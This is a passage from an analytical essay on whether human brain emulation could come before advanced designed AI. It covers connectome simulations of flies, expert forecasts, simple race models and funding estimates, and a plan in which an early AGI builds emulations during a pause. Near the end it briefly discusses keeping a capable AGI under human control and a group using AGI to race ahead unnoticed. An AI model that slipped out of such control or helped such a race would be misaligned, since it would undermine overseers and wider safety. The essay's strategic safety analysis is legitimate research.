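Tuthill and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* how misleading such a video can be. The Transmitter reports that they first posted the work two weeks after Eon's announcement, and in response to it. They connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. Since a worm has no legs, the walking must have come from the trained network. Lifelike behaviour is therefore poor evidence of a faithful brain model if the modeller has trained any part between the brain and the body.

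A more impressive result came in October, in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026). The team built a model of 172,433 neurons from the wiring of one female fly, without training any of it. One fixed rule turned smells and approaching objects into activity in the sensory neurons, and another turned activity in the leg neurons into steps. The simulated fly found its way around obstacles to 95 per cent of the smells in nine arenas. The real wiring clearly mattered, because the fly reached only 18 per cent when the team shuffled the connections so that each neuron kept the same number of partners but not the same ones. It reached 2 per cent when they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off. The fly could also learn to avoid a smell it had previously approached, once the team added a rule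 that weakened certain synapses in response to dopamine.

The same experiment shows that the wiring leaves out a lot. Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways with known roles in real flies, and only seven passed every test. One of the failures needed an electrical connection that the wiring diagram does not record. In the memory centre, any smell activated 68 per cent of the cells that should respond selectively, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly. The team had to cut one class of synapses to 15 per cent of its original strength to correct this. Stronger activity in the legs on one side turned the simulated fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. *The cyborg fly* (2026), a study from November, likewise reports that reflexes survive when engineered actuators move the body but that coordination needs stand-ins.

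By late 2026, researchers have complete wiring diagrams of flies and models that reproduce some fly behaviour, but they do not have an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, which requires the model's inner workings to match the animal's. Success with flies may not carry over to people. Mineault points out that fly brains are wired much alike and that the wiring drives much of what they do, whereas learning shapes much more of what the mammalian cortex does. A human emulation would therefore depend more heavily on the slow rules, which scientists understand least.

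Mouse research is at a much earlier stage. A programme at the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033. Researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024, as many as a human brain has, but they guessed the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. They also gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, at most a fifth of the real number. The simulation tested what supercomputers can handle, so it is little evidence of how soon anyone could emulate a person.

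### Forecasts for emulation

Sandberg's older estimate gave a median date of 2064 for human emulation. The most detailed recent forecast, by Schons, is based on technological trends and dozens of conversations with experts. Schons expects that scientists could build an accurate, well-tested emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's, within three to eight years. If they succeed, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and the first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

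Schons calls these dates optimistic and says the mouse could easily take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. That puts the first human emulation between the late 2040s and the late 2090s, and Sandberg's 2064 falls well inside that range. Schons also expects the first human model to be generic, because modellers will have to pool data from many brains. It would not have any particular person's memories. Binder adds that it probably could not learn. Such a model would not satisfy most people who want emulation first, so they would have to wait longer than these dates suggest.

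AI has already sped up emulation research by tracing neurons, but Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue and can go no faster than the chemistry allows. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and even with much more funding, it would take years to train scientists and set up laboratories.

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts on digital minds, a group of researchers and forecasters, which kind of computer system would be the first to have subjective experience. The median answers, collected early in 2025, were 50 per cent for a machine-learning system, 15 per cent for a brain simulation, 10 per cent for something else, and 20 per cent for no computer system ever having it. They caution that their sample probably overrepresents people who see digital minds as plausible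 or important.

The 15 per cent doesn't measure the chance that emulation beats designed AI, because only conscious systems count as digital minds. If designed AI surpassed humans in 2032 without being conscious, and a conscious emulation of a human followed in 2070, the emulation would count as the first digital mind despite losing the race by 38 years. Conversely, a conscious but fairly limited AI might appear before an emulation that still arrives ahead of AGI. The category also included simulations of animal brains. Caviola and Saad asked a question closer to this one, whether any digital mind would exist before AGI. The median answer was 27.5 per cent, but that covered conscious machine-learning systems as well as emulations. One reason participants gave for a low number was that emulation could come before AGI only if developers agreed to stop work on machine-learning AGI, which is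 essentially the argument for a pause.

### Forecasts for designed AI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, early 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, reviewed forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Prediction markets, and models that extrapolate from computing power, had central estimates in the 2030s. Some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047.

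The survey's median date of 2047 is about when Schons hopes to see the first human emulation, but this doesn't show that the race is close. Schons's date is an optimistic one for a generic model, and it depends on earlier successes with small animals. The survey's date is a median, so half the probability lies earlier. It also dates from 2023, when the median had moved 13 years closer in a single year, and AI has improved enormously since then.

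In the same survey, the researchers put the full automation of human labour at 2116, which would leave emulation plenty of time but is less relevant here. That estimate includes the time the economy takes to adopt the technology, whereas emulation-first concerns what AI can do, whoever has adopted it. The 69-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions also suggests that we shouldn't rely too heavily on either. Sarma and colleagues report that changing the wording alone can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

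Measured progress is better evidence. Sarma and colleagues suggest two developments that should make people reconsider forecasts of a distant AGI: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI systems automating more than half of AI research. The strongest models now often finish day-long software tasks, and a two-week project, at ten working days, is a little over three doublings longer. AI's share of the research at the leading companies is growing too. The remaining weaknesses may be hard to fix, and progress is easier to measure in software than in most fields. Still, designed AI already does work that people pay for across much of the economy, while no one has yet faithfully emulated a worm.

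If designed AI would otherwise surpass humans in 2035, and the first human emulation arrives between 2048 and 2098, emulation loses by 13 to 63 years. The size of that gap matters to anyone who wants emulation first, because a pause in designed AI would have to last that long.

### What would let emulation win

A simple model gives a rough idea of the odds. Suppose that nobody can finish a human emulation in the next 20 years, and that after that it has an even chance of arriving within a further 20. Its median date is then about 2066, close to Sandberg's. Suppose also that designed AI has an even chance of surpassing humans within *m* years. If each technology has the same chance of arriving in every year in which it is possible, and neither affects the other, the chance that emulation comes first is

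2^(−20/m) × m/(m + 20)

Emulation's chance of winning is the chance that AI has still not surpassed humans after 20 years, when emulation is assumed to become possible, multiplied by the chance that emulation wins from then on. For someone who expects AI to surpass humans in about 5 years, emulation has a roughly 1 per cent chance. This rises to 8 per cent for someone who expects it to take 10 years, and to 25 per cent for someone who expects 20, which is close to the survey's estimate of 2047. If emulation needs 30 years to become possible, perhaps because people insist on a copy that can learn, the chance under the 10-year forecast falls from 8 per cent to 4 per cent.

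The model treats AI as equally likely to arrive in any year, which may overstate or understate emulation's chances. If progress is steady, AI is unlikely to miss its expected date by decades, and emulation's chances are lower than in the model. Some participants in Caviola and Saad's survey thought instead that AGI would come either soon or not for a long time. On that view emulation's chances are higher, because the delay could be long if current methods of building AI stop producing progress.

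Emulation needs AI to trace neurons and needs advanced chips to run the result, so a war that cut off the supply of chips, or a collapse in investment, could delay both technologies. Emulation would benefit most from a stall in which AI could still trace neurons but for decades could not match people at, say, planning research or learning on the job. Such a stall is possible, but it would have to begin soon, when AI is improving quickly and companies have strong incentives to overcome whatever is blocking them.

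Emulation could also win by arriving much sooner than expected. For emulation to win in the mid-2030s, scientists would have to emulate a human at about the time Schons hopes for a reliable emulation of a fly or fish. The slow rules would have to turn out to be simple, and before anyone had shown that the method worked on a mouse, someone would have to build thousands of microscopes of a kind that does not yet exist. This looks much less likely than a long stall in AI.

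For people who expect AI to surpass humans within about ten years, a 1 to 8 per cent chance that emulation wins unaided seems reasonable. The chance should be lower still if only a copy of a particular person counts. Most of that chance comes from scenarios in which AI progress stalls for decades without government intervention. A pause would have made little difference in those scenarios, so the small chance that emulation wins anyway gives people who want emulation first little reason to be less in favour of a pause.

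## Whether emulation could be sped up instead

People who want emulation to come first could fund research to improve its poor odds, without asking anyone to slow down designed AI. If enough funding could make emulation arrive first, they would not need a slowdown.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) called this kind of strategy differential technological development. It means speeding up technologies that reduce risks and holding back those that create them, so that protection arrives before the danger. *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett and colleagues, gives the example of low-emission technologies, which governments have favoured because they can replace more harmful ones.

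Someone who funds emulation without trying to slow designed AI uses only half of the strategy, but Eth thought it was the better half. Few people work on safeguards, which for Eth included AI safety research and some of the tools for emulation, so each extra researcher makes a large difference. Attempts to slow AI would meet resistance from people with money at stake, and might lead AI researchers to dismiss all talk of safety as alarmism. If only the careful developers stopped, the careless ones would still build the AI.

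That last worry applies mainly to voluntary restraint, since an enforced pause would bind careless developers too. Eth is right that extra funding achieves more in a small field, but this doesn't show that funding can change which technology arrives first. If emulation needs forty more years, doubling the pace of research still leaves it twenty years away.

### Davidad's plan for uploads by 2040

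David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, presented a much more ambitious plan at a Foresight Institute workshop. He said it might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023), he discussed it with Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI and others, and one of them estimated that it would take 15 years and about $500 billion.

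1. Biologists grow organoids, which are small clumps of human neurons, thin enough for a microscope to record all the neurons firing.
2. Technicians preserve and slice the same organoids and take detailed images of the dead tissue, with labels on the important proteins.
3. A machine-learning team trains a model to predict the recorded activity from those images.
4. Robotic assembly lines build a huge number of microscopes, which scan a human brain. The trained model turns the scan into equations that a computer can run.

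Davidad worked out the cost of the microscopes during the discussion. Swelling the tissue elevenfold in each direction turns 1,400 cubic centimetres of brain and spinal cord into about 1.9 cubic metres of gel. One microscope, at the speed he had in mind, would take about 6 million years to image it. Finishing in ten years would take 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each. The world currently makes a few hundred comparable instruments a year. Sandberg thought mass production would greatly reduce the price, since the last microscopes would cost 1.4 per cent as much as the first if every doubling of output cut the cost by a fifth. If someone can build the faster microscopes in Binder's estimate, the project would need several hundred times fewer of them.

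Davidad worried more about the proteins. Neurons signal through proteins in their outer membranes, and he expected dozens of kinds to differ enough to matter. The scan would have to show how densely each kind covers each part of every neuron, and nobody knew how to label so many kinds in one sample. He thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that this would block the project.

The size and shape of a synapse might be enough to predict its proteins. If so, X-rays from particle accelerators could scan the brain much faster and more cheaply, with equipment that davidad estimated would cost only $3 billion. But to find out whether size and shape are enough, researchers would first have to label the proteins in samples from every area of the brain, so they would need the difficult technique anyway.

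Sandberg's main concern was that the researchers might never find out what they were missing. If they record from living tissue, scan it, simulate it and get the wrong answer, the fault could lie in the recording, the scan, the simulation, or something in the brain that nobody thought to measure. A model with enough adjustable numbers can fit the data well and still be wrong, so a team could spend years adjusting a bad one. Organoids are a limited test because they don't do anything, whereas a worm can at least show whether it still remembers where it found food.

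The most important objection for people who want emulation first concerns memory. Davidad argued that an emulation could ignore most of the brain's chemistry because people react quickly, and chemicals diffuse too slowly to carry signals far in that time. Several readers replied that learning takes minutes or hours and may well depend on the slow chemistry. Davidad agreed that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. He thought they might still be useful if people could break hard problems into short pieces. But he doubted that even uploads that could form memories would save the world, and he had stopped pursuing the plan by the time of the discussion.

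If a fully funded project started in 2027 and kept to the 15-year schedule, the first upload would run in 2042. The uploaded person would probably be unable to remember previous conversations.

### What ordinary budgets would buy

Nobody is offering half a trillion dollars, and Binder puts current spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Binder thinks a billion dollars would buy much less than the decade or more of progress that this rate suggests, because such a small field cannot absorb the money quickly. If AGI is less than five years away, Binder expects extra funding to have essentially no useful effect.

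Some steps also take a fixed time. Neurons growing in a dish need one to three months to mature before an experiment can start, and the chemical preparation of a brain takes several weeks however many people work on it. Other investments may prove worthless. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain helps with emulation only if the technicians labelled the right molecules, and nobody will know which ones are right until someone has worked out the slow rules of learning. A serious attempt to work out those rules would be the most valuable early investment, but almost nobody is making one, and it may require AI that is already close to AGI.

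Binder considers it very unlikely that anyone will scan a whole human brain before AGI, whatever donors spend. In the memo, Binder therefore makes rough estimates of how much sooner emulation would follow AGI if donors spent more beforehand: $10 million would save 0.15 months, $100 million 0.3 months, and $1 billion half a month. The savings are small because AI would redo or overtake most of what people had done.

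Binder then asks what nine days, or 0.3 months, would be worth. Suppose that governments halt further AI development after AGI, and that it takes *T* = 12 months to build emulations during the halt. Arriving Δ = 0.3 months sooner makes a difference only if the halt would have survived until the earlier date and collapsed before the later one. If *h* is its hazard rate, the chance of collapse per month, the probability of this is about

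exp(−hT) × (1 − exp(−hΔ))

This chance peaks at only 0.9 per cent, when the halt lasts 12 months on average. Binder considers 0.3 per cent more realistic. Binder also estimates a one in ten chance that emulations would be useful, a one in ten chance that world politics would then allow the halt, and a ten-percentage-point cut in the risk of catastrophe if emulations arrive in time. Multiplying these by the 0.3 per cent implies that $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million.

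All these inputs are guesses, and Binder calls the framework deliberately stylised. The result also depends on AI doing most of the science. If a pause began before AGI, people would have to do more of that work, and early funding might shorten the wait by years instead of days. Without a pause, the estimate weakens the case for emulation-first, because a shorter wait after AGI doesn't help someone who wants emulation to come first for its own sake, and only slightly helps someone who wants emulations at work before AI becomes dangerous. Binder accepts that spending on the scale of the AI industry, hundreds of billions of dollars, would bring emulation noticeably closer, but doesn't expect anyone to spend that much before AGI.

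### Technology coupling

Funding for emulation could also speed up AI, because emulation research can help people build neuromorphic AI, a coupling that worried Salamon and Bostrom. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom predicted that emulation research would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude, distorted copy of a person. Eth notes that the builders of brain-like AI may be able to substitute their own algorithms for parts of the brain they don't understand.

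A two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit considered whether to speed up emulation. Although the participants thought there was only about a 14 per cent chance of a good outcome if designed AI came first, their best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation. This was mainly because they thought the work would, if anything, make superintelligence arrive sooner, which would lower the chance of a good outcome.

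Some opponents of emulation research now argue that it does harm at every stage except the last. They agree that a finished human emulation could help greatly. But they argue that long before anyone has one, researchers will be able to reproduce parts of what makes brains intelligent, such as the way a neuron changes over hours, and AI companies are well equipped to use those parts to build more capable AI. A project that stalls after solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem will therefore have helped mainly AI companies. The opponents expect most projects to stall in that range, because an emulation must be almost completely human before anyone can trust it, whereas a much rougher copy can be useful to an AI developer.

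They have considered several ways around the problem. Researchers could fill the gaps in their knowledge with machine learning, but the result might behave like the original for half a minute and then diverge as its non-human learning rules took effect. They could try to copy a brain without understanding it, but anyone who can copy a whole brain can copy a piece of cortex first. They could work in secret, but so large a project would probably leak. Or they could leave out the slow learning rules, which would keep the most dangerous knowledge out of reach but make the emulation much less useful, since a mind that is accurate for only a minute can do little that language models can't already do.

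There is a market for such discoveries. Flourish is developing brain-inspired models that need far less power than large language models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). The reported $500 million is more than ten times what Binder thinks emulation research gets in a year. The opponents concede that if a company like this has already worked out the brain's algorithms, an emulation project would add little danger, and it might then be worth trying to finish one quickly.

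Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, is also suspicious of projects that aim at human emulation, but makes an exception for some connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. Byrnes distinguishes the parts of the brain that learn, above all the cortex, from parts such as the hypothalamus and brainstem that supply innate drives, including those behind compassion. Engineers who understood only the learning parts might build a very capable AI without knowing how to make it care about anyone, so Byrnes wants scientists to understand the drives first.

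Wiring maps would help with that. In the cortex, a map shows mainly what an animal has learned and little about how it learns. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with its own job, and researchers carefully work out about ten of these a year. At that rate, the work will take centuries. The opponents reply that people who built advanced AI to study its safety also promised a lot of safety for a little acceleration. The opponents think that went badly, so they want funders to be very sceptical of anyone who offers the same bargain.

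Byrnes's argument is a good reason to map the hypothalamus, but it gives much less support to the idea of getting emulation first. Byrnes hopes that if a complete human wiring map already exists when scientists work out the brain's algorithms, emulation might follow soon after brain-like AI, perhaps at almost the same time. Even then, brain-like AI would arrive slightly earlier, and only strict secrecy and luck could give emulation a few years to itself.

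Eth proposed nanoscale neural probes as a technology that emulation needs and neuromorphic AI might not. The probes would record activity inside and between cells in a living brain. Eth thought emulation was unlikely without them, because much of the brain's processing happens at that scale and may work differently in a dish. The probes would also speed up neuromorphic AI relative to designed AI. But Eth expected emulation and neuromorphic AI to arrive close together, and designed AI at a quite different time, so a shift of a few years was more likely to change whether emulation or neuromorphic AI came first than to change the order of either relative to designed AI.

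Nobody has built such probes on the scale Eth had in mind, and designed AI is now so far ahead that emulation would not come first even if it beat neuromorphic AI. The probes might also be more dangerous than Eth acknowledged. If researchers could watch living synapses change, they might work out how the brain learns, the discovery that opponents of emulation research fear most.

Binder thinks the danger of hastening AGI is tiny at present budgets. Binder estimates from the history that neuroscience contributes about 3 per cent of progress in AI, and $100 million is about 7 per cent of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying these gives 0.2 per cent of a year, so a $100 million investment in emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day, or by four days on Binder's highest assumptions.

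The opponents could accept Binder's estimate for small budgets. They think little has passed from neuroscience to AI because neuroscience has not got far, and they expect much more to pass as emulation gets closer. If we naively scale the estimate up to davidad's $500 billion, AGI arrives 11 years sooner, which is absurd for anyone who expects it within ten. Still, a small harm per dollar is not reassuring when the plan is to spend thousands of times as much. On the other hand, if designed AI surpasses humans within a few years without help from neuroscience, there is not much left to speed up. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* suggested that short timelines might have made the worry moot.

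### Enhancing people biologically

Enhancing people's biological cognition is another way to get more capable minds that begin as humans. In the same article for The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that the most attractive path to superintelligence might be an indirect one that starts with such enhancement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a ban on superintelligence research, argue for enhancement in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It. They think people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might be able to tell whether they had solved AI alignment or only thought they had. They worry less about enhanced people's values than about an AI's, because enhanced people would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else, but they accept that such a group might try to seize power.

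*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* compares techniques and sets a target of seven standard deviations above the average, a level that roughly one person in a trillion would reach by chance. It favours germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell with many of the genetic variants associated with high IQ. Current genetic scores explain a little over 12 per cent of the variation in IQ. The gain from selecting on such a score is roughly the strength of the selection times the square root of that share, so a selection of ten standard deviations would raise IQ by a bit more than three standard deviations, or about 50 points. That is less than half the target, and better scores or exceptionally able parents would have to supply the rest.

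Biologists also have to learn how to put the cell into the right epigenetic state (the pattern of chemical marks that controls which genes are active), or the baby may not develop normally. If the first such children were born in 2033, which is optimistic, they would not turn 25 until 2058. Yudkowsky and Soares think enhanced researchers would then need years or decades to work on aligning AI. If designed AI would otherwise surpass humans in 2035, a pause would have to last at least 23 years for these researchers to start work, and perhaps 30 to 40 for them to finish.

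Emulation would require a pause of 13 to 63 years on the dates used earlier, so enhancement doesn't clearly need a shorter pause. The length of a pause for enhancement would be easier to predict, though, because children grow up on a known schedule. Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but the techniques look weaker. *Overview* estimates a maximum gain of two or three standard deviations from editing genes in adult brains, because the edits would miss many cells and much of the brain's development is already over. Linking brain areas electronically would probably take more than a million connections to have a major effect, and current implants provide fewer than ten thousand.

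Enhancement has a clear advantage over emulation because its technology coupling is much weaker. Biologists can identify which genetic variants are associated with high intelligence without learning how the brain produces it, so a half-finished programme gives AI companies little they can use. *Overview* considers emulation riskier partly for this reason. But the children cannot consent to it, and *Overview* expects germline engineering to be the most politically contentious of these methods. Byrnes adds that enhanced people would be better at building dangerous AI as well as at making AI safe.

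Some people who want human-derived successors would prefer enhanced humans to emulations, since nobody doubts that people with bodies are conscious. But they would still need designed AI to wait. *If Anyone Builds It* states that enhancement cannot run alongside AI development, because even much smarter people would probably not solve alignment under the time pressure of an arms race.

### How much slowing would still be necessary

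In the simple race model above, emulation becomes possible after 20 years and then has an even chance of arriving within another 20. Suppose a crash programme halves both periods, so that the median arrival date is 20 years away. This is generous, since davidad's plan would take 15 years and would probably produce uploads that cannot learn. Suppose also that AI has an even chance of surpassing humans within 10 years, and that it makes no progress during a pause and afterwards needs as long as it would have needed without one. The chances that emulation comes first are then as follows.

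| Pace of emulation research | No pause | 20-year pause | 40-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 8% | 33% | 67% |
| Twice as fast | 25% | 75% | 94% |

Without a pause, doubling the pace of emulation research triples emulation's chance of coming first, but only to 25 per cent. If the programme also helped AI researchers, so that AI needed 8 years instead of 10, that chance would fall to about 19 per cent. For someone who expects AI to surpass humans in about 5 years, doubling the pace gives emulation only an 8 per cent chance. To reach even odds with no pause and a 10-year forecast for AI, emulation research would have to go more than four times as fast, with a median date for a human emulation about nine years away. Neither Binder's estimates nor davidad's plan gives any reason to think that money could speed it up that much.

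Funding could therefore replace a pause only for someone who expects AI to take several decades. Anyone who expects it sooner still needs a pause, but funding could make it shorter. In the table, a 20-year pause with faster research gives emulation a better chance than a 40-year pause without it. The pause would also make the money more useful, since new laboratories would have time to train people and learn which molecules to measure before scanning anyone.

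## Whether AI could come first and build the emulations

Designed AI could do much of the research that emulation needs. Developers would let it reach roughly human level, then use it to work on emulation before making anything more capable. This plan still requires a pause, but the pause would start after AGI and might last a few years instead of decades.

### How the idea developed

At the end of the 2011 talk, Salamon briefly suggested that a partially controlled AGI might produce emulations, which might then produce a more sophisticated AGI. Shulman (2023) gave some reasons for trying this in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*. He was answering *We have to Upgrade*, which proposed that people connect their brains to machines to avoid losing control to AI. Shulman replied that such people would keep up with AGI for a few weeks or months at most, because AI would keep improving while their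 brains stayed much the same. He thought emulation was a relatively promising project for early AGI because engineers could speed up an emulation, copy it and gradually enhance it.

The plan also weakens the worry about technology coupling, because brain research can't speed up the arrival of AGI once AGI exists. Discoveries about the brain's algorithms might still help someone build superintelligence, however.

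MIRI (2017) had a similar plan that did not mention emulation. A careful project would build an AGI with the bare minimum of abilities and use it for a small set of scientific and engineering tasks, enough to end the immediate danger. Humanity would then have a stable period to decide what to do next. By January 2024 MIRI's leaders had reversed the order and thought that people should enhance their own intelligence, for example by uploading, before trying to align AI.

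In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "enhanced human labor" to mean the work of people much more capable than anyone alive today. Emulations qualify only if they keep the original person's motives as well as their abilities. Carlsmith classes a copy that has lost the person's values as AI.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* treats enhanced human labour, including brain emulation, as a fallback. Carlsmith's preferred plan is to have AI do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. If that fails because nobody can get such work out of AI safely, trustworthy emulations would be a real help. If it fails because research at that level isn't good enough, it is less clear why emulated experts would do better, at least until someone enhanced them. Carlsmith favours emulation over other kinds of enhancement because it alone avoids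 biological limits on speed and copying, and *AI for AI safety*, another essay in the series, lists enhanced labour among the things AI could help to unlock. Carlsmith still expects most versions of the fallback to need significant restraint from AI developers, and thinks it unwise to count on them.

A more cautious variant uses only narrow AI. Carlsmith mentions a "scientist AI" built for this one job, and *Two paths to win the AGI transition* proposes delaying AGI while people use AI tools to build digital humans. If this worked, emulation would come before AGI. But Binder thinks that working out the slow rules of learning takes abilities close to AGI. With weaker tools, people would have to do more of the science themselves, and the pause would be longer.

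### A schedule for the months after AGI

Binder's memo estimates how long emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow and money were no obstacle. The work has three main steps, and each has to produce results before the next is worth starting.

| Step | Months | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalization | 3 to 12 | Each batch of neurons grows for 1 to 3 months before an experiment can start |
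| Validation on mice | 2 to 4 | A scan takes weeks, and a mistake may mean scanning another brain |
| Human scan | 2 to 4 | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

These figures add up to between 7 and 20 months. Binder calls about six months very optimistic and thinks more than twelve is realistic. In the memo's summary, Binder says emulation could come several years after AGI, but probably not several months after.

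The range for functionalization is wide because it depends on how far computer simulation can replace experiments. In the best case the researchers need two batches of neurons, one to derive the rules and one to check them. If simulation doesn't help much, they need three or four.

Simulating the molecules in a single synapse for long enough to see it learn would cost $20,000 to $2 million on AI chips. Nobody has yet adapted today's software to run on them, and without that change the simulation would cost 10 to 100 times as much. An experiment on real neurons costs $30 to $100, but it shows only one moment of the process, whereas the simulation shows every moment. AI also has more room to improve simulations than experiments, because it might find algorithms that make each simulation thousands of times cheaper. It can choose better experiments, but it can't make neurons grow faster.

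AI would save the most time on tracing neurons through the images and correcting the tracing mistakes. Binder expects AGI to remove this bottleneck entirely. The computing for automatic tracing might cost only $0.5 million to $5 million.

The microscopes are a bigger problem. Binder's one-year scan needs 16,000 of them, so a two-month scan would need about 96,000. Factories now make a few hundred comparable instruments a year. The parts would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Factories could build the microscopes while other teams worked out the rules, but only if somebody ordered them before knowing whether emulation would work.

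Validation may be the most optimistic part of the schedule. Two to four months is enough to see whether an emulated mouse runs a maze like a real one, but hardly enough to see whether its memory and temperament stay normal for a year. Errors in the learning rules would cause slow changes of this kind. Running the emulation at several times normal speed would help if researchers already had good long-term records of living mice to compare it with. A cautious team might also want to test the method on monkeys before killing a human volunteer to scan the brain.

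### Could it go much faster, or much slower?

Someone who expects a great deal from superintelligence may think this schedule is too slow. In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman describes going from millions of scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs to the equivalent of billions and trillions, and says it would be surprising if so large a change did not transform the world. With that much effort, someone might find a brain-scanning method that Binder has not thought of.

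Binder doubts that AI could come first and build the emulations. The scan has to extract petabytes of information from more than a litre of tissue, capturing details 15 nanometres across. Light microscopes can resolve details of about a thousandth of a millimetre in a living brain, but only to a depth of one millimetre. Magnetic scanners can image the whole brain, but a hundred times less sharply. X-rays could image dead tissue without slicing it, but at the speeds achieved so far, scanning a human brain would take millions of years.

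Machines small enough to work inside the brain might get around these limits. *The future will be weirder than that* suggests that superhuman AI, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could develop molecular nanotechnology in about five years. This estimate is a guess, and it gives little support to a faster schedule because five years is longer than Binder allows for the whole project. It also assumes superhuman AI, and the plan was supposed to stop short of building superintelligence.

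Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is much less hopeful about speed in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects AI to achieve a century's progress in neuroscience within 5 to 10 years, and he thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle. But he thinks technological and social obstacles will probably delay it beyond that period, even with powerful AI.

Amodei gives no breakdown, so it is hard to say exactly where he and Binder disagree. They probably differ partly because Binder counts only the time that biology and engineering require. Binder's schedule leaves out the time needed to get permission for a procedure that kills the patient, and it assumes that somebody spends about $10 billion on equipment without hesitating. With ordinary delays, two to five years after AGI seems more likely than one. If Amodei is right, the wait exceeds ten years and the plan loses most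 of its advantage.

### A shorter pause at a harder time

On the dates used earlier, waiting for emulation without AGI's help would require a pause of 13 to 63 years. A pause of two to five years looks far easier to accept. Bostrom, too, has advised pausing late and briefly, for reasons that don't depend on emulation.

But the halt would start when the incentive to continue was strongest. AGI would already be doing valuable work across the economy, and the company or country that improved it first could gain an enormous advantage in science and war. Breaking the halt would also take less time than breaking an earlier pause. A group that already had AGI could set it to work on AI research and might get far ahead within months, before anyone else noticed, and each government would know that its rivals could do this.

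A halt's chance of surviving depends on its length and its hazard rate, which is the chance that it collapses in a given month. If the hazard rate after AGI were ten times as high as it is today, a three-year halt would be as likely to fail as a 30-year pause that began now. Nobody knows the real ratio, and seeing AGI at work might frighten governments into cooperating, which would lower the rate.

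The AI's capabilities also have to stop at a level high enough to do the neuroscience but low enough that people can still control the AI, and there may be no such level. Carlsmith describes a similar "sweet spot" for alignment research, in which people get a lot of useful work out of AI that has no way to do catastrophic harm.

### Why emulations would lose to AI that kept improving

The halt couldn't end when the first emulation started running, because an emulation's work would cost far more than a person's. Binder's central estimate is that one emulation needs about 20,000 top-end AI chips. At $2 an hour per chip, that comes to $40,000 an hour. An emulation running at one to five times human speed would therefore do an hour of human work for $8,000 to $40,000. That is 40 to 200 times the cost of a highly skilled employee, who costs about $200 an hour.

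An emulation needs the chips mainly for their memory. A neuron in the cortex fires only a few times a second, so a well-written program can save a great deal of calculation by leaving most synapses alone until a signal arrives. But it still has to keep the state of every synapse in fast memory. That takes about 3.5 petabytes, and each chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation needs around 40,000 chips. Binder reduces this to 20,000 by assuming that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses without changing how the person thinks, which nobody has tested.

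The comparison may even make emulations look better than they are, because it counts every hour as a working hour. An accurately emulated brain would presumably need to sleep, and the chips would cost just as much while it slept.

Hardware will get cheaper, but this would lower the cost of AI as well as emulations because both run on the same hardware. If the cost of running an emulation halved every three years, an hour of its work would cost the same as an hour of a skilled human's work after 16 to 23 years. Binder calculates that the chips for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, or about 200 copies if future models need a hundred chips each. An AI model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation would need several hours at $40,000 an hour.

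Engineers might reduce the computing power an emulation needs by distillation, which means training a smaller network to imitate the full emulation. Binder thinks this could work for the next few seconds of someone's behaviour, but is much less confident that it could capture how a person's beliefs and memories develop over months. To collect examples of that development, engineers might have to run the full emulation for years of its own experience. The smaller network might not be an emulation either, because a network that only imitates what someone does has the same weakness as the language model trained on a diary.

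For these reasons Binder thinks emulations could make a difference only if everyone stopped improving designed AI and did not resume while the emulations worked. Binder uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million top-end chips by the end of 2027. One per cent of them could run 50 emulations for about $17.5 billion a year. At five times human speed, those 50 would together gain 250 years of experience every calendar year. If they needed a thousand years of combined experience to learn how to control superintelligence, the halt would have to last four more years after they started. Someone planning a two-year halt to build emulations should therefore expect to need a longer halt to use them.

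### Trusting the AI that does the work

All this assumes that AGI stays under human direction for years while doing science that people can't fully follow. MIRI's 2017 plan required the project to have a long enough lead to spend time on safety, and its developers to be able to explain how the AGI used its computing power and which problem each part was solving. MIRI did not think any project at the time was secure and careful enough to carry out the plan. Nobody understands today's large models in that much detail.

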